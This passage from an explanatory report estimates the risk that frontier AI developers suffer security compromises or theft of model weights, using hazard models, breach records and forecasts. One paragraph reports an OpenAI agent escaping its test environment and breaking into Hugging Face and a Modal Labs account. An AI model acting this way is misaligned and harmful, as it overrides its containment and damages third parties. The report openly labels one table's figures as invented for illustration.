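The 3% is only a rough guide. The model predicts that 10% of companies have several incidents in the same year, fewer than the published odds imply, so it doesn't fully capture the concentration of incidents. Some of that concentration may also arise because a first incident attracts other intruders or makes journalists look more closely. A company may have no known incidents because it rarely detects or discloses them, in which case its true risk could be well above 3%.

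### Firms outside the range of the data

Frailty represents unmeasured differences between firms in the cohort. A forecast for a firm unlike any of them also relies on the assumption that the covariates have the same effects on that firm.

The Cyentia Institute's 2020 chart of risk by revenue shows how extrapolating to larger firms can overstate their risk. The yearly chance of an incident rises from 0.06% for firms with revenue of $1 million to $10 million to 11.65% for those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Over these four revenue groups, each tenfold increase in revenue multiplies the hazard by about six. Extending this pattern to firms with $10 billion to $100 billion predicts a hazard of 0.73 a year, or a 52% chance of an incident. The chart gives a 25.5% chance for these firms, so the predicted hazard is about 2.5 times the one the chart implies.

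The reported interval would give little warning of this error. In a model with one covariate and a hazard that is constant over time, the standard error of the predicted log hazard is about √((1 + z²)/d), where d is the number of events and z is the firm's distance from the average breached firm, in standard deviations of the covariate among breached firms. With 50 events, the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.3 in either direction for an average firm and by a factor of 2.4 for a firm three standard deviations away. The wider interval allows for error in the estimated slope, but it still assumes that the slope is the same that far from the average. Adding more firms near the average narrows the interval without testing that assumption. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that a model of the wrong form may never reach the best possible performance, however large the sample.

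Even a small change of population can affect how well a model performs. Ogundimu and colleagues built their models on patients from the rest of the United Kingdom and tested them on patients in Scotland, where the models performed less well. For that test, 25 or more events per covariate was a better choice than ten. Firms in most pairs of industries surely differ more than Scottish and English patients do.

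The data can also lack a combination of covariate values. A cohort may contain many firms with 500 employees and several with great strategic value, but none with both. A standard Cox model would still produce a forecast for such a firm by multiplying the two hazard ratios. Checking that each covariate lies within its observed range would not reveal the problem.

An analyst can show this uncertainty by fitting several plausible shapes and reporting all the forecasts. In the revenue example, a curve that levels off at $10 billion predicts a 12% chance for the next group, while the straight line predicts 52%. The chart's 25.5% lies between them, but an analyst without data on firms that large could not have known where in that range the figure would fall.

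## Applying the method to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers lie outside the range of almost all the data described so far, so an analyst has to combine those data with the developers' own short record.

### What intruders reached

By November 2026, four compromises at two developers, Google and OpenAI, were public and fairly well documented. Prosecutors attribute two of them to employees.

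| Developer | What happened | Began | Firm found out | Public learned | What the intruder reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | An engineer copied files | 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 | More than 500 files, some about AI data centres |
| OpenAI | A hacker entered a staff forum | By April 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Discussions of AI designs |
| OpenAI | Attackers tampered with a software library | May 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | Two employees' devices and some credentials |
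| OpenAI | An engineer allegedly bugged a meeting room | By September 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 | Recordings of dozens of meetings |

The public did not learn of the forum breach for at least 15 months. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), but the breach became public only when two people spoke to the *New York Times*. Jackson (2024) explains in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that OpenAI kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It did not tell law enforcement either, because it did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

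At Google, the engineer allegedly spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account. To avoid notice, he first pasted them into a note-taking app and converted them to PDFs, according to the indictment described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google investigated and concluded that he had stolen "numerous documents", ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports.

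The software library was TanStack, which many companies use. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). PhoneWorld's *OpenAI Confirms Security Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11 May, two days before OpenAI's announcement.

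The meeting-room case is still before the courts. Staff found a recording device behind a television, and prosecutors say they later found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, many of them about possible trade secrets (*Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, The Straits Times, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) distinguishes from theft of trade secrets and economic espionage.

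None of these accounts describes a theft of model weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented case at any company as of December 2025. It does mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

The evidence for two cases at Anthropic is weaker because it comes from traders' comments on the Manifold prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*. One trader mentions a blog post in an unsecured data store, an exposure that need not have involved an intruder. Another mentions unauthorized access in April 2026 to a preview of the Claude Mythos model, through the company Mercor, and adds that Anthropic said the weights were not stolen.

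The count of four cases is a minimum. Journalists follow OpenAI closely, and a criminal charge makes a case much easier to find, so a less publicized compromise at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek could easily be missing from the count.

### Break-ins by a developer's own agent

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models and datasets (TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). The same agent also got into an account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*. These intrusions count as compromises of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, not of OpenAI, so they belong in the data only if the cohort includes AI platforms as well as developers.

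Including platforms could also change the answer on model weights. Criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. In the second attack, they reached its development machines through a cloud provider and took datasets and "other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Inc. Russia, summarizing the company's statement, lists model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) instead connects the first attack with partially created models. Fireworks offers open models, whose original weights are already public, so the loss presumably involved versions that customers had adapted.

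Adding these three platforms because they were breached would repeat the mistake of starting from a database of breaches. A valid cohort would also have to include the platforms with no known compromise.

### A cohort of four developers

A cohort needs a list of firms fixed before the outcomes were known, and the Manifold market supplies one. Its traders bet on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack took the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026 a trader described the market as two and a half years old, so its creator probably chose the four names in late 2023, before the Google theft or the forum breach became public.

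Suppose the cohort opens on 1 January 2024 and closes on 31 October 2026. Each developer can contribute up to 2.83 firm-years, and the whole cohort up to 11.3. An event's date is the day the public learned of it, as in the F5 example.

The definition of a first known compromise needs a small change for Google and Meta. Both are large, older companies, and over 60% of the Fortune 1000 had a known incident within a single decade, so each probably had its first known compromise long before 2024. The analyst can instead use the first compromise of a firm's AI work that becomes known after the cohort opens.

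The broad event is any case in which someone obtains, without permission, internal information from a developer's AI work or access to the systems behind it. The narrow event is the theft of a proprietary model's weights. Neither covers distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, because the rival doesn't have to break in.

Under the broad definition, Google has its event in March 2024 and OpenAI in July 2024. OpenAI's two later compromises don't count, because it had already left the at-risk group by then. Meta and Anthropic are right-censored. That makes two events in 6.4 firm-years, or 0.31 per firm-year. Other reasonable choices give quite different rates.

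| Choice | Events | Firm-years | Events per firm-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main count | 2 | 6.4 | 0.31 |
| Also count the April 2026 access at Anthropic | 3 | 5.8 | 0.52 |
| Leave out theft by employees | 1 | 9.0 | 0.11 |
| Use the date each compromise began | 0 | 5.7 | At most 0.53 |

The last row depends on when each compromise began. The Google theft and the forum breach both began before 2024, so both developers were already compromised when the cohort opened. A strict analysis by starting date would exclude them and leave only Meta and Anthropic. Neither has an event, so the data give only an upper 95% limit on the rate, about 3 divided by the firm-years. Counting the April 2026 access would raise the number of events from zero to one.

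For the narrow event, the four developers had no known theft in the eight firm-years to the end of 2025, which gives an upper limit of 0.37 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the whole industry, so an analyst could use a longer list. Ten developers over three years give 30 firm-years and a limit of 0.10. This lower limit depends on the assumption that all ten developers face the same hazard. If spies are interested only in the original four, adding the other six lowers the limit without providing any evidence about those four.

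### Four estimates of the yearly chance

The simplest estimate applies the Cyentia Institute's 9.3% for a typical organization to every developer. This assumes that developers are typical, and it has the two problems described earlier: the figure counts lost laptops and accidental disclosures, and its denominator leaves out firms with no recorded incident. Developers may also face a different mix of threats. Insider misuse has never ranked above fourth among the incident types in the Cyentia Institute's data, but two of the four developer cases involve employees.

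The second estimate multiplies 9.3% by two factors from the same study, 1.55 for the information sector and 2.49 for revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion, which gives 36% a year. For the revenue group just below, the factor is 1.20 and the result is 17%. A developer whose revenue grew from $9 billion to $11 billion would therefore seem to double its risk, even if its defences and secrets stayed the same.

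There are other reasons to distrust the 36%. If information companies with incidents tend to be large, the sector and revenue factors partly measure the same thing. The factors also apply to probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, and applying them to the hazard instead lowers the result to 31%. The study's figures for the sector also conflict, which is a bigger problem. Its trend chart gives information firms an 8.4% chance of an incident, slightly below the typical firm, while a factor of 1.55 implies 14%. Manufacturing has the highest chance on the same chart, 11.2%, but a factor of only 1.03. Starting from 8.4% and applying only the revenue factor gives 21%.

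The third estimate uses the developers' own record. The main count gives 0.31 events per firm-year, or a 27% chance of at least one event in a given year. The 95% interval is wide, from 4% to 68%, because the main count includes only two events, and it doesn't account for the other ways to count.

There is too little data to choose between the first two estimates. Two of the four developers had a known compromise between January 2024 and October 2026, which would be unsurprising under either estimate. If each developer had a 9.3% chance every year, there would be a 25% chance that two or more had a known compromise in that period. If each had a 36% chance every year, there would be a 32% chance that two or fewer did.

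The fourth estimate comes from a hazard model of a wider group of technology firms, with strategic value as a covariate. Nobody appears to have published such a model, so the figures here are invented to show how it would work. An analyst lists 400 firms, including makers of chips, defence electronics and cloud software. Experts who don't know the firms' incident histories rate 40 of them as high in strategic value, and the analyst then follows all 400 for five years.

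| Strategic value | Firms | First known compromises | Firm-years | Events per firm-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 40 | 12 | 170 | 0.071 |
| Other | 360 | 28 | 1,730 | 0.016 |

The hazard ratio is 4.4, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 8.6. A high-value firm has a 6.8% chance of a known compromise each year, with an interval from about 4% to 12%. That interval is far narrower than the one from the developers' own record, because the model uses 12 events at high-value firms instead of two. But the estimate applies to AI developers only if intruders target them about as often as they target chip designers and defence suppliers, and succeed about as often.

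An analyst who is unsure how closely other high-value firms resemble AI developers can combine the data from both groups. If the other firms' 12 events in 170 firm-years count in full, adding the developers' two events in 6.4 firm-years raises the rate only slightly, from 0.071 to 0.079 per firm-year. If the analyst thinks the resemblance is loose and gives the other firms' data one-sixth weight, the combined rate is 0.12. The weight is a matter of judgement, because the developers' record is much too short to test it.

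### What the plain average assumes

The best argument for the plain average is that anyone can see what it assumes. It is a single number with one main assumption, that the developer is like the other firms in the data. A critic can easily point out that frontier developers are more attractive to spies than a typical firm, so the figure is probably too low for espionage. The model with strategic value assumes that experts score value in a way that matches what intruders want, that the hazard ratio applies to a kind of firm that was not in the data, and that the effects of value and size multiply. With only four developers, nobody can test these assumptions for years.

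But using the plain average also means assuming that the hazard ratio for strategic value is exactly 1, which is harder to defend than 4.4 or 2.2. Leaving out a covariate is reasonable when there is no evidence about it, but the targeted-email studies suggest that intruders' interest differs greatly even between firms and people in similar positions. A fitted model gives an estimate of the difference, with an interval, so a critic who thinks that AI weights attract twice as much interest as chip designs can double the hazard and see how the results change.

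The second estimate assumes that effects multiply, as the hazard model does, but nobody fitted the two factors together or checked the result against later incidents. It also has no factor for strategic value, so a maker of office software with the same revenue would get the same 36%. Until someone fits the fourth model, an analyst would do better to report the plain average and the developers' own interval side by side.

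### Detection matters more than the choice of method

All four estimates concern known compromises. The next table divides each hazard by the detection probability, p, to estimate the chance of any compromise, known or not.

| Estimate | Known compromises | All, if p is 0.5 | All, if p is 0.2 | All, if p is 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical firm | 9.3% | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| Typical firm with two factors | 36% | 59% | 89% | Over 99% |
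| Developers' own record | 27% | 47% | 79% | Over 99% |
| Hazard model (invented data) | 6.8% | 13% | 30% | 76% |

The highest of the four hazards is about six times the lowest, but lowering p from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies every hazard by ten. The other assumptions matter less than p. Different ways of counting the developers' events give rates from 0.11 to 0.52, a factor of nearly five, and the interval for the hazard ratio in the invented model spans a factor of about four.

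There is little evidence on the true value of p for AI developers, but the forum breach suggests that it is well below 1. If the two sources had said nothing, OpenAI would have had no known compromise until May 2026, and the main count would be two events in 8.2 firm-years instead of 6.4. OpenAI knew about the breach, so p was low because of non-disclosure rather than failed detection. Detection could also be a problem, since some employees argued that controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its programme working. A former employee's complaint is not evidence of a compromise, but where any employee with access to the code could see the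 details of many projects, it would be hard to spot one who was copying them for someone else.

How much reassurance developers can take from the absence of known weight thefts depends on p, the probability that a theft becomes known. If every theft becomes known, no known theft in 30 firm-years gives an upper limit of 0.10 thefts per firm per year. If p is 0.2, the limit rises to 0.5, and if p is 0.05 it rises to 2, which rules out almost nothing. p probably depends heavily on the thief. A criminal group would want to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom, and each of those would tend to reveal the theft. A state could run the model in secret for years. The record is therefore decent evidence that criminals rarely steal weights from these developers, but weak evidence about states.

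### Attackers with better tools

A hazard estimated from past years predicts next year's only if attackers' capabilities stay about the same, and in 2026 there was good reason to doubt that they would. Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack on it from start to finish. TechCentral reports that Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, told Reuters that such breaches were possible with technology available well outside the frontier laboratories. His employer may benefit from such claims, but if he is right, AI developers should expect such attacks from others as well.

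AI tools may also weaken an unintended defence, the complexity of a firm's code. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository so dense and complicated that it may have deterred intruders, but AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI says the repository contains no model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is elsewhere, under strict access controls.

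The faster the hazard is rising, the larger the resulting error. For example, an analyst might average the hazard over five years, with equal firm-years in each, and use that average to forecast the sixth.

| Yearly growth in the hazard | Sixth year's hazard, relative to the five-year average |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 |
| 9% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 5.2 |

The 9% is roughly the growth implied by the Cyentia Institute's figures for a typical organization between 2008 and 2024. If that pace continued, the forecast would be too low by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in p. If AI tools doubled the hazard every year, the error would be as large as the difference between the first two estimates. But the hazard needn't double when attackers' capability does, because they still have to choose a target and get past its defences, and defenders have AI tools too.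 In August 2026, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

AI tools might change the hazard ratios less than the baseline hazard. If they triple every firm's hazard, the hazard ratio between high-value firms and others stays at 4.4, and the analyst only has to update the baseline from recent data. But the ratio could fall if cheap automated attacks make ordinary firms worth attacking, or rise if AI tools give more attackers the skill to break into well-protected high-value firms. An analyst could check for such a change by estimating the ratio separately for the years before and after 2025, but would need far more than 12 events at high-value firms to detect a change that wasn't very large.

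### Published forecasts of weight theft

On 9 May 2026, the Manifold market price implied a 41% chance that one of the four developers would disclose a theft of weights before 2027. Assuming the risk is spread evenly over the four developers and the remaining 236 days, this equals a rate of 0.20 disclosed thefts per firm-year, or an 18% chance a year for each developer.

That rate is high compared with the record. If it had applied since January 2024, the chance of no disclosed theft by the day of the forecast would have been only about one in seven. The traders may have expected the hazard to rise, which would be reasonable given the new tools. But the market is also thin and uses play money. One bet of 78 units moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The trader who made it put the chance at 18%, and another put it at about 25%. These estimates correspond to 0.08 and 0.11 disclosed thefts per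 firm-year.

The second trader reasoned that an attacker would have to get in and take the weights rather than code or documents, and that the developer would have to be willing to announce it. The last condition is the disclosure part of p, so a 25% forecast for disclosed thefts is compatible with a much higher chance of theft. According to the same trader, the security forecast of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, places a successful theft by China in early 2027. Neither that date nor the market price comes from a hazard model fitted to a cohort.

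The developers' safety policies don't supply a rate either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Anthropic's policy as it stood before a revision in February 2026. The policy's security standard was meant to stop attackers including organized criminals, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to prevent theft by states. The paper criticizes the policy for setting no quantitative threshold for the security measures to meet.

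A hazard model could express such a threshold as a maximum yearly chance of theft for each kind of attacker, but the developers' own record could not show that they had met it. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is at most 1% a year would take about 300 firm-years without a theft. Four developers would need about 75 years to reach that total, and that assumes every theft becomes known.
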